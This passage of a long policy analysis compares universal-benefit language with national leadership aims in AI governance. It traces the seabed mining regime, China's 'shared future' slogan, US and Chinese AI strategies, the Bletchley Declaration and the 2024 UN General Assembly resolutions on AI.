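These changes met most of Reagan's objections. Britain, Germany and Japan joined, and the Convention now has 172 parties. President Clinton signed the Agreement and sent it to the Senate with the Convention in 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on either. Weakening the sharing duties brought in most of the rich countries but not the United States, whose refusal had done most to prompt the change. The fixed price was gone after 1994, so it cannot explain why the United States has stayed out since then.

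Nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially, but this probably has less to do with the Convention than with metal prices and the difficulty of lifting rocks from several kilometres down. The United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, as a stopgap until a treaty was ready, and four companies or consortia obtained exploration licences under it in 1984. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that two of these licences are still active and that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin holds them. The company is outside the Convention and free of its payments, yet forty years have passed without a mine opening under its licences.

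The 1980 law had its own small sharing duty, a tax on miners of about 0.75 percent of the metal's value. The money would go into a fund for international revenue sharing, and would come to $3.75 million a year for the mine in the example above. *The Ore Without a Common Court* (Perera, 2026), a self-published analysis, notes that Congress limited the tax to ten years but set no time limit on the right to mine. The tax lapsed in June 1990.

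### The American order of April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the 1980 law, to speed up its reviews of mining in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied soon afterwards through an American subsidiary. At least half a dozen other companies followed.

In January 2026 NOAA let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single step, and the subsidiary did so the next day. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company raised the area it wanted to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Alberts and Alegría found that some American applicants want sites in the zone that the Seabed Authority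 has already contracted to others under the Convention, and some want sites that it holds in reserve for developing countries.

NOAA argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that a country which never joined the Convention does not need the Authority's permission. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this. Kim Doster, NOAA's communications director, said the industry was ready to recover the minerals "for the benefit of the United States"; the corresponding wording in Article 140 of the Convention is "for the benefit of mankind".

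Rivalry with China is one of the motives. *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an article supporting the project in the conservative American outlet PJ Media, cites an estimate that China refined 78 percent of the world's cobalt in 2024. A government that fears losing its supply has a reason to hurry, and forgoing the nodules in the name of mankind would not reduce that fear. The article is sceptical about how much the mine would help, since the company still has to find somewhere to process the nodules.

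By late 2026 no commercial permit existed. NOAA had certified one of the subsidiary's exploration applications, which meant it judged the company and its plans adequate. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, accuses the agency of keeping the relevant documents from the public. In November the company said that NOAA expected to decide on the combined application for exploration and mining by mid-December. PJ Media explains that this decision again concerns certification, although some headlines called it a permit decision. An environmental impact statement and another round of public comments would follow. van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within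 Two Months*, in a newsletter friendly to the industry, reports that the NOAA official Erik Noble promised to issue the first mining permit within twelve months.

The American government does charge for minerals in its own waters. In November 2026 it auctioned leases in the waters off American Samoa, with a royalty of 2 percent for the first five years of production and 5 percent after that (van Dyke, 2026, *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*). This royalty and the Convention's charge may not apply to quite the same value, but the comparison suggests that the Convention's original 12 percent was steep and that 5 percent was not unreasonable.

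The Authority has not yet settled what mankind would receive from a mine it oversees. finanzen.at's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported on 1 August that the Authority's Assembly had ended its 2026 meeting without agreeing on mining rules. More than 45 states now want a moratorium until scientists know more about the damage. The Authority also extended the exploration contract of The Metals Company's subsidiary in Nauru, although a sister company was seeking an American permit outside the Authority's system. If that permit comes first, American law will not require the first commercial mine on the international seabed to pay the Authority anything.

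## Shared-future and leadership language enter AI policy, 2012–2022

The People's Republic of China took up China's seat at the United Nations only in 1971, so it had no part in writing the treaties on Antarctica and outer space. Its own universal-benefit clause came decades later, as a Communist Party slogan now officially translated as "a community with a shared future for mankind". The shared-future framing applies this slogan to AI.

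### A phrase with an owner

Hu Jintao, then leader of the Chinese Communist Party, used the phrase "community of common destiny" as early as 2007 to describe mainland China and Taiwan, according to the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He extended the idea to all mankind in his report to the Party Congress on 8 November 2012. In a passage quoted in Stella Chen's *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, Hu called on each country to accommodate the legitimate concerns of others and to promote common development while pursuing its own. Xi Jinping succeeded Hu at that congress. In Moscow the following March, Xi said that countries depended on one another more than ever before.

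In the second half of 2015, Chinese officials changed the English translation from "destiny" to "future" but kept the Chinese wording. The official title of Xi's address to the UN that September used the new version, according to Echowall, a European site about China. Stella Chen thinks the officials had realised that "destiny" sounded inevitable to foreigners and made China's foreign policy look expansionist. She considers "future" a poor translation of *mingyun*, which is closer to "fate".

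The Party wrote the phrase into its constitution in October 2017, and the national legislature added it to the state constitution in March 2018. That year Yang Jiechi, the Politburo member responsible for foreign policy, called building such a community "the overall goal" of China's foreign affairs work, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Community of Common Destiny for All Mankind*. Chinese diplomats therefore had strong reasons to get the phrase into as many international texts as they could.

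In March 2017 the Security Council used China's "shared future" phrase in a resolution on Afghanistan. A year later the UN Human Rights Council voted on a Chinese resolution that contained the phrase. Twenty-eight members voted in favour, 17 abstained and only the United States voted against. The American delegate complained that Beijing was trying to write its leader's thoughts into the language of human rights.

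In June 2020 India and five Western countries objected to the phrase "shared vision for a common future" in a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. The phrase is hard to oppose if taken literally, but it echoed Chinese political language. Nobody had associated "all mankind" in the Antarctic Treaty with a single signatory, but by 2020 a government that endorsed a line about a common future could seem to be siding with China.

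### What the phrase promises

Chinese accounts emphasise problems that no country can solve alone. In *Chinese Terminology*, an explainer from the state broadcaster CGTN, Chen Xieyuan lists climate change, sustainable development and terrorism. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a Party journal described China's shipments of masks, medical gear and testing kits to more than 150 countries as the idea in practice. The idea's defenders also say it does not threaten sovereignty, because each state keeps its own political system and stays out of the others' internal affairs. That probably appeals to governments that have faced American sanctions or criticism of how they treat their citizens.

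Critics doubt that the idea is so harmless. The Center for Strategic Translation, an American project that translates Party documents, defines it as the use of global interdependence to reshape the international order in China's favour. Tobin (2018), in *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance*, warned China watchers not to dismiss the phrase as empty propaganda, because it helps explain Beijing's intentions in areas from trade to cyber operations. Stella Chen objects that Chinese usage turns human rights questions about what a government may do to a person into questions about development, security and the equality of states.

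Both sides describe much the same world, in which sovereign states develop together and do not judge each other's conduct at home, but they disagree about who gains most from it. The promise of a "community with a shared future" includes a say in world affairs for governments but not for their citizens. It does not specify how to divide the gains or limit what any member may build, so one member could be far stronger than all the rest.

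### China's plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out goals for three dates. China was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a "world-leading level" in some of its AI by 2025, and reach that level in AI theories, technologies and applications generally by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion yuan (about 150 billion dollars at the exchange rate of the time) in 2030.

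The plan's opening paragraph calls for building "China's first-mover advantage", and a later passage describes AI as a new focus of international competition. The plan argues that the matter is urgent because the major developed countries were already issuing AI strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and security. It also acknowledges that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. A section on military–civilian integration calls for the rapid use of AI in national defence, including in command and decision-making.

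These aims make the plan a dominance strategy, though perhaps a milder one than it appears in English. In the DigiChina translation, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major centre" is also possible. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), vice science minister Wang Zhigang said the plan would help make the country "a global leader" in science and technology. Foreign readers mostly took the stronger meaning.

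The same document also calls for China to take an active part in the global governance of AI, deepen cooperation on laws and rules, and work with others on common problems such as "robot alienation and safety supervision". It recommends open-source sharing, joint research centres and the creation of international AI organisations, as China did nine years later in Shanghai.

Much of this cooperation was meant to help China catch up. The passage on international resources, for instance, encourages Chinese companies to buy foreign firms and open laboratories abroad, and encourages foreign companies to do research in China. It also calls for spreading AI in the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Those countries might well benefit, but the plan doesn't commit China to any amount of help or give them a say in its priorities.

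The shared-future phrase does not appear in the plan, although Xi had been using it for four years. It entered Chinese AI policy in June 2019, when an expert committee under the science ministry published eight principles for responsible AI. The committee gave building a community with a shared future for mankind as one reason for the principles, and called for AI to improve humanity's common well-being. China added this language of universal benefit while keeping the plan's 2030 targets for leadership in AI.

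### American leadership and French humanity

On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It stated that the United States led the world in AI and that keeping the lead was of paramount importance to its economy and security. The order directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open more government data to researchers and help train workers, but it provided no new money.

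The order also covered the rest of the world, mainly as a market and a source of danger. It directed American officials to promote an international environment that opened markets to the country's AI companies while protecting its technological advantage from strategic competitors. The order did not name China. Its protections for civil liberties and privacy were for Americans, and it did not promise to share the gains from AI with other countries.

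The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more direct. Congress had created it in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the Commission urged the United States to win the technological competition with China, whose "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The aim was to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

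The Commission did propose some cooperation with US rivals. It wanted regular talks with China on science and technology, and it wanted the United States to declare that only human beings would authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The proposed declaration was more specific than anything in the texts about humanity, because it identified one decision that no government should hand to a machine. But the United States would have given up little by making it, because Washington had no known plan to automate that decision.

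In March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron presented France's national strategy, "AI for Humanity", and promised 1.5 billion euros of public money by 2022. The strategy covered ethics and public trust, but it also aimed to keep researchers in France and make the country a leader in AI. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the governments outside the United States most often associated with describing AI as a competition to spur others to action were those of France and Russia. French officials evidently urged their country to compete even though its strategy was named for humanity.

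### People and planet

Between 2019 and 2021, three international bodies adopted general principles for AI. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, recommended that AI should bring beneficial outcomes "for people and the planet". A month later the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopted these principles under Japan's presidency and described them as non-binding. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a much longer recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021.

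| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | Adhered | Not a member, did not adhere |
| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | Not a member at the time | Joined in adopting it |

Only the G20 text had the support of both the United States and China. Under it, governments and companies should respect human rights, explain how their systems work and keep them secure, and states should cooperate. A government could do all of this and still spend as much as it liked on competing for the lead in AI, so neither country had to revise its strategy to sign. The United States had accepted the OECD version three months after Trump's order on AI leadership.

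UNESCO's text was more demanding, rejecting the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China joined the consensus, although its 2017 plan had called for video analysis and biometric identification in policing and for a "new social credit system". Chinese officials may not have thought these plans were what UNESCO meant, and the recommendation left that judgment to them. The United States had left the agency at the end of 2018, for reasons unrelated to AI, and did not return until 2023, so its absence is little evidence of what it thought of the text.

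In 2020 the United States also accepted universal language on AI because it would help in the rivalry with China. France and Canada were setting up the Global Partnership on AI to promote AI that respects human rights and includes everyone. The United States had held out, partly from fear that the group would lead to heavy regulation. When it joined that May, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, argued that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's misuse of technology. China was not a founding member.

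### The case against race rhetoric

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), of the University of Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of an AI race was itself dangerous. They distinguished three dangers.

The first arises even if no one is racing. A frightened public and its leaders have little patience for slow discussions among many groups about how AI could benefit everyone. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI guidelines, adds that once people believe there is a race, ethical considerations look like obstacles, and developers are tempted to drop them. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that if it restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind its Chinese competitors.

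The second danger is that the talk starts a real race, in which developers neglect safety and states move closer to conflict. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, race rhetoric has the opposite effect to a believable pledge. With hidden capabilities, a scare that raised the stake from 46 to 70 would raise the risk of disaster from 46 to 64 percent. Frightening people may also be easier than reassuring them, because a pledge lowers the stake only if rivals trust it, while a warning can raise the stake as soon as people think it might be true.

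The third danger comes if someone wins. The winner, whether a state or a company, could have great power over everyone else.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted leaders and researchers to describe AI as a shared priority for the global good. Countries could work together on AI for problems that threaten all of them, and developers could compete for a reputation for responsibility. In slides for a 2019 meeting, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh described an ideal in which AI as capable as people is "a globally cooperative venture" and the world is convinced that everyone will share in its benefits. He listed a global agreement on those benefits as an open topic. Reaching that agreement was a much larger task than changing how people described AI, because someone would have to write terms that a suspicious government could rely on.

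One objection to the paper's argument is that politicians may talk about a race because there is one. The paper partly accepts this, saying that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitions for global leadership. A defence minister who read the Chinese plan's section on military use had reason to worry. If the threat is real, softer language could leave a country unprepared.

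But events after 2017 give their argument some support. The Chinese planners had cited developed countries' strategies as a reason to hurry, and American officials and contractors then cited the Chinese plan for the same purpose. Transformer describes how companies exploited the alarm. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, so it is not an independent test of his views.

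The effect of rhetoric is hard to isolate. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the technology was also improving quickly, and the military would probably have wanted more of it without any talk of China. The claim that rhetoric caused the increase should meet the same standard of proof as claims about pledges, and by that standard the evidence is only suggestive. There is better evidence that Americans misread what China was racing towards. As late as October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

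In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) suggests another reason the misreading may have come easily. She connects American talk of an AI arms race with older racial fears of China, which earlier critics of the rhetoric had largely overlooked. If McInerney is right, China's assurances meet with racial prejudice as well as the ordinary suspicion between competitors, and better wording will not remove that prejudice.

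By 2021, governments had adopted much of the language that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended, but they used it alongside the language of leadership that the two had hoped it would replace. The texts about leadership were also closer to policy. In October 2022, three years after the United States and China had both endorsed the G20 principles, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Several of the people who shaped the restrictions had worked at the same few research centres and government offices, and one of them, Jason Matheny, had served on Schmidt's Commission.

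## Beijing's initiative and the Bletchley Declaration, autumn 2023

The United States tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China on 17 October 2023, a year after imposing them. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and a market economy, according to Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. Over the next fifteen days, Xi Jinping announced a plan to govern AI for the benefit of humanity, and President Biden signed an order meant both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to spread the technology's benefits everywhere. Both governments then endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England.

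### Equal rights to develop AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs linked the initiative to the "community with a shared future for mankind", the Party phrase missing from the 2017 AI plan. On 23 October, China's UN ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records.

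The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a universal-benefit clause near the beginning. It calls on countries to build open and fair governing mechanisms "to promote AI technologies to benefit humanity" and to help build a shared future. A later paragraph makes human wellbeing the goal of AI development, on the premise of "ensuring social security", which presumably refers to public order rather than welfare benefits.

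In a more pointed passage, the initiative gives all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but the description closely fits how Beijing saw the American chip rules. The drafters probably had the first restrictions, of October 2022, in mind, since they can hardly have written the passage overnight.

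The principle of equality in the Outer Space Treaty had mostly suited the leading space powers. In the Chinese text, China, whose chip industry was weaker, used the principle to claim what the United States was withholding. A right to develop AI is of little use without chips, so the United States could honour the clause only by selling them to China again. China would have had less to give up, though it was not entirely blameless. In August 2023 it had begun to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

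The Initiative's calls for restraint therefore apply mainly to the United States. China's own commitments are softer. Suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, everyone should share knowledge and release AI on open-source terms, and developing countries should receive an unspecified amount of help. All countries, "especially major countries", should take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. The UN General Assembly excluded this subject from its 2024 resolution, so the Initiative at least covers it, but no one can verify whether a country has adopted such an attitude.

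Beijing's initiative offered more on decision-making about AI than most later declarations did. It called for a stronger voice for developing countries and supported UN discussions about a new international institution to govern AI. Those discussions would proceed by consensus, with full respect for differences between countries' policies, so China would have kept a veto.

At a meeting on technical standards in early November, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed treating the Initiative as a guide for new standards and a key part of the country's international exchanges, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China. The proposal fits the view that the Initiative was an instrument of Chinese diplomacy, but it also fits a sincere intention to carry the Initiative out.

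### The dispute over inviting China

The British government had meanwhile invited China to a summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November. AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* reports that a series of security disputes, including the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, had already strained relations.

On 26 October Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, urged him to withdraw China's invitation to the summit. She argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" and that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit, as Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China to attend flagship*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. Bob Seely, a Conservative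 MP who also wanted a tougher line on Beijing, thought the invitation was broadly good news. He accepted that China might watch what others did and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before talks began.

The same day, Sunak (2023) defended himself in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, arguing that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* reported that Beijing had accepted, but that he still could not say with complete certainty that its officials would come.

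Truss's warning about broken promises would have been a strong argument against a treaty with demanding obligations, but it was weaker against a declaration, which would give China few commitments to break. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that she had also stressed the need to work with allies. She partly got her way on this, as the British planned to admit Chinese officials only on the first day and reserve the second for like-minded countries.

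Sunak was also negotiating a text, and by 19 October he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). In his speech on 26 October, he said that making the UK a global leader in safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

### Biden's order of 30 October

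Two days before the summit, Biden signed an order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. The table lists the order's leadership aims beside its pledges of cooperation, using the wording in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

| Leading | Cooperating |
|---|---|
| The speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment" | Promote safety "with other nations, including our competitors" |
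| Innovation and competition will "allow the United States to lead in AI" | Build and promote safeguards "with the rest of the world" |
| "the companies and technologies of the future are made in America" | "ensure that AI benefits the whole world" |

Biden's executive order tried to reconcile American leadership in AI with benefit to all humanity. It said leadership is "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", but also means pioneering safeguards and promoting them abroad. The United States can lead in safeguards without a rival needing to lose anything. But other parts of the order use "lead" in the ordinary competitive sense. Biden wanted the world's AI talent to come to America "not just to study, but to stay", which would keep those researchers from working in countries such as China or India.

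In the order's eleventh section, "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", Biden turned the international aims into tasks. He told the Secretary of State to expand work with "international allies and partners" outside military and intelligence matters. Officials had 270 days to write a plan on technical standards and a year to publish a guide to AI in global development. The section does not mention the competitors Biden had referred to earlier, so no official had a task or deadline for talks with China.

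Still, Biden's policy was milder than Trump's 2019 order, which had promised foreigners no share in the gains. Biden promised them one in a document that his officials had to follow. Foreign governments could not hold him to it, because the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an entry in a legal database, records that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Later that month, in an order published by the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under it. In 2023 a cautious rival would have had to give Biden's promise less weight because his successor might not keep it.

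### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI in landmark* (2023). Russia was not among them. New Zealand joined almost a year later.

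The governments used universal language four times in the Bletchley Declaration. In the opening paragraph, they affirmed that "for the good of all" AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. This makes the good of all a reason for AI to be safe, which doesn't require making it available to everyone. An American official could endorse the sentence and still deny China advanced chips, arguing that Chinese military AI would be bad for the world.

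The next paragraph calls for the opportunities of AI "to be used for good and for all, in an inclusive manner", at home and globally, in areas such as health, education, food security and clean energy. A Chinese official could cite this passage against the chip rules. Both governments could therefore sign without settling their main dispute, and each could later cite the Declaration against the other.

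The Declaration welcomes policies that "could help developing countries" build their AI capacity, but no government promised a particular share of the gains. In a separate announcement at the summit, the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners committed £80 million to an AI programme in Africa. A week earlier, Sunak had said the UK was investing almost £1 billion in a supercomputer.

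The passages on risk are more specific. They cover "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the time, along with some narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also accepted Sunak's word, recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

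The Bletchley Declaration cites the rapid and uncertain pace of change in AI and the "acceleration of investment in technology" as reasons why understanding these dangers is especially urgent. The reference to investment is the closest it comes to mentioning a race. It calls for faster learning about the dangers but does not suggest slowing investment.

In the operative parts of the declaration, the governments resolved to cooperate on identifying and understanding frontier risks, to act on them "as appropriate", to support an international network of safety research, and to meet again in 2024. Each government would write its own policies, which might differ according to national circumstances. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The governments said that companies building the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for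 safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

The Declaration sets no limit on training or releasing AI, provides for no inspections, and does not mention chips or military use. Beijing endorsed the text even though it omits China's claim to equal rights and its objection to coercive measures, the demands that mattered most to Beijing.

The participants did discuss stronger measures. The table compares some of these with what they agreed over the two days, using the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

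| Subject | Agreed | Left for later summits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risks | A scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Tools to forecast what a model could do before anyone trains it |
| Testing | Some governments and companies would work together on tests | Governments would test models early in training |
| Release | No rule | Developers might have to prove a model safe before release |
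| Company commitments | Voluntary | Governments would write them into law |

A duty to prove safety could have restrained companies, since any company without convincing evidence would have had to wait. DatacenterDynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak* reported that the opposition Labour Party also wanted binding rules.

### What the rivals said

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Wu said that China developed AI "with the goal of delivering benefits for all", according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He also repeated the Initiative's demands for equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of a country's size, and for the release of AI on open-source terms, Coulter, Sandle and James reported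 for Reuters. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that the remark about rights alluded to the chip restrictions.

Raimondo's department had tightened those restrictions fifteen days earlier. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) acknowledged the rivalry but said that "even as nations compete vigorously" they had to look for global solutions. She recalled that the superpowers of the nuclear age had together created "global mechanisms of assurance".

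The history of those mechanisms is less encouraging than she implied, since the IAEA's inspections did not cover the two largest arsenals. Raimondo also called on every country to keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands", words she could have used to defend the chip rules.

Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London that day. She said the United States would work "with our allies and partners" on international rules for AI (The Washington Times, 2023). Her press secretary, Kirsten Allen, had announced that the trip would advance the administration's "global leadership" (Allen, 2023).

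On 2 November, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed, without China, to collaborate on testing new models. The participating governments included the United States, the UK, Japan and Singapore, and the companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments would work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". There were good reasons for excluding a rival, because tests for dangerous capabilities can reveal how to build a weapon. Still, the exclusion left China, which had joined in the declaration's promise to benefit everyone, with no part in the summit's most practical arrangement.

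### Whether the summit changed anything

Some critics had said that Sunak should not invite China, and others that he could never reach an agreement with it. "Both were wrong", he said in his closing speech at the AI Safety Summit (Sunak, 2023). He described the Bletchley Declaration as the first international statement on the nature of the risks from AI, and said that both the United States and China had endorsed it. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, also thought it important to have China there, since it and the United States were the main developers of some of the most advanced models.

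In Roussel and colleagues' Trust case, each state needs reassurance about how much the other fears a catastrophe. A shared statement of risk could provide it, but Beijing and Washington gave up nothing by agreeing that harm could be catastrophic, so a government without that fear could also have signed.

Bengio's report offered a better way to build a common view. Sunak modelled it on the UN's climate science panel, and every country at the summit agreed to nominate experts. Governments that disagreed about chips could at least compare evidence about risks, and scientists have to give reasons that others can check. Several worried Chinese scientists, including the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao, had already co-authored a paper, dated 26 October, calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel thought they might have cleared it with officials. If so, Chinese leaders may have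 shared the concern, or they may have hoped that safety talks would give their own AI companies more time.

The safety institutes are the most tangible result. The UK and the United States each announced one, so that governments could test models instead of relying on the developers. A year later, institutes from nine countries and the European Commission held the first meeting of an international network. China was not a member. According to TIME, Raimondo told the meeting that advancing AI "as quickly as possible, just because we can" was not smart. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* credited Sunak with concrete announcements, which nobody could have guaranteed beforehand.

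The institutes are hard to attribute to the Declaration, however. Sunak announced the British institute six days before the governments endorsed the text, and Raimondo presented the American one as a way of carrying out Biden's order. The summit probably gave both governments a deadline and an audience, which is a reason to hold summits but not evidence that the words "for the good of all" had any effect.

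The United States and China continued to compete. Washington kept the new chip rules in place, and both governments still aimed to lead in AI. Drexel said that anyone who saw the two countries coming together at Bletchley would "miss the forest for the trees", because Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China. He also doubted that they could cooperate on narrower problems. American diplomats complained to him that China put its contest with the United States ahead of shared concerns such as climate change. He suggested that if Beijing concluded it could not keep up, it might come to favour strict international safety rules as a way to hold the Americans back.

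Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having good relations. This is a fair answer to Drexel's doubt about narrow cooperation. But the treaty's main restrictions fell on countries without nuclear weapons. A similar bargain on AI might keep dangerous models away from terrorists while the United States and China went on competing.

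The testing plan came closest to restraint, because a government that found a dangerous capability before release might have persuaded the company to wait. But the plan gave no government the power to block a release, and no Chinese company took part.

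## Seoul and the United Nations resolutions, 2024

Only three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In 2024 the United States and China each took a draft resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, where most of the 193 voting members are developing countries. The Assembly adopted the American resolution, 78/265, on 21 March and the Chinese resolution, 78/311, on 1 July. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution.

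Journalists read this in two ways. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) treated China's support for the American draft as a hint of further cooperation on AI safety. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) described the July resolution as another round in a "tug of war" between the United States and China over which would dominate AI. On the first reading, the two countries had found common ground that might later support restraint. On the second, they were competing for the votes and goodwill of developing countries, and promises to humanity were an easy way to do so.

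### The two resolutions compared

The American wording below comes from the draft the UN General Assembly adopted in March, and the Chinese wording comes from the Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The numbers refer to operative paragraphs.

| Subject | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Universal-benefit clause | "for the benefit of all" (preamble and 6) | "artificial intelligence for good for all" (preamble), "benefits for all" (4 and 8) |
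| Digital divides | Resolves to bridge them (1) | The same, in the same words (1) |
| Help for developing countries | Funds, training, and help to use data and computing power (4) | More financing (2), training, joint laboratories (5) |
| Human rights | States should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law (5) | Human rights "must be respected" (3) |
| Safeguards | Seventeen recommendations, several on testing and risk (6) | Weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI (7) |
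| Business | A "non-discriminatory business environment" (9) | The same phrase (6) |
| Next step | Looks forward to a Global Digital Compact (11) | A report from the Secretary-General (15) |
| Military AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Adoption | Without a vote | Without a vote |
| Sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140, including the United States |

China's Resolution 78/311 reaffirms the American Resolution 78/265 in its preamble and reuses much of its description of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The main difference is that the Chinese resolution concentrates on how poorer countries can get access to AI, while the American one concentrates on how governments should control it. The American resolution includes advice on testing systems before release, reporting incidents afterwards and labelling AI-generated images.

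The American resolution's paragraph on human rights is the most demanding in either document. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot comply with international human rights law or that poses undue risks to human rights. China co-sponsored the resolution and, as with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, could decide for itself which of its systems the paragraph covered.

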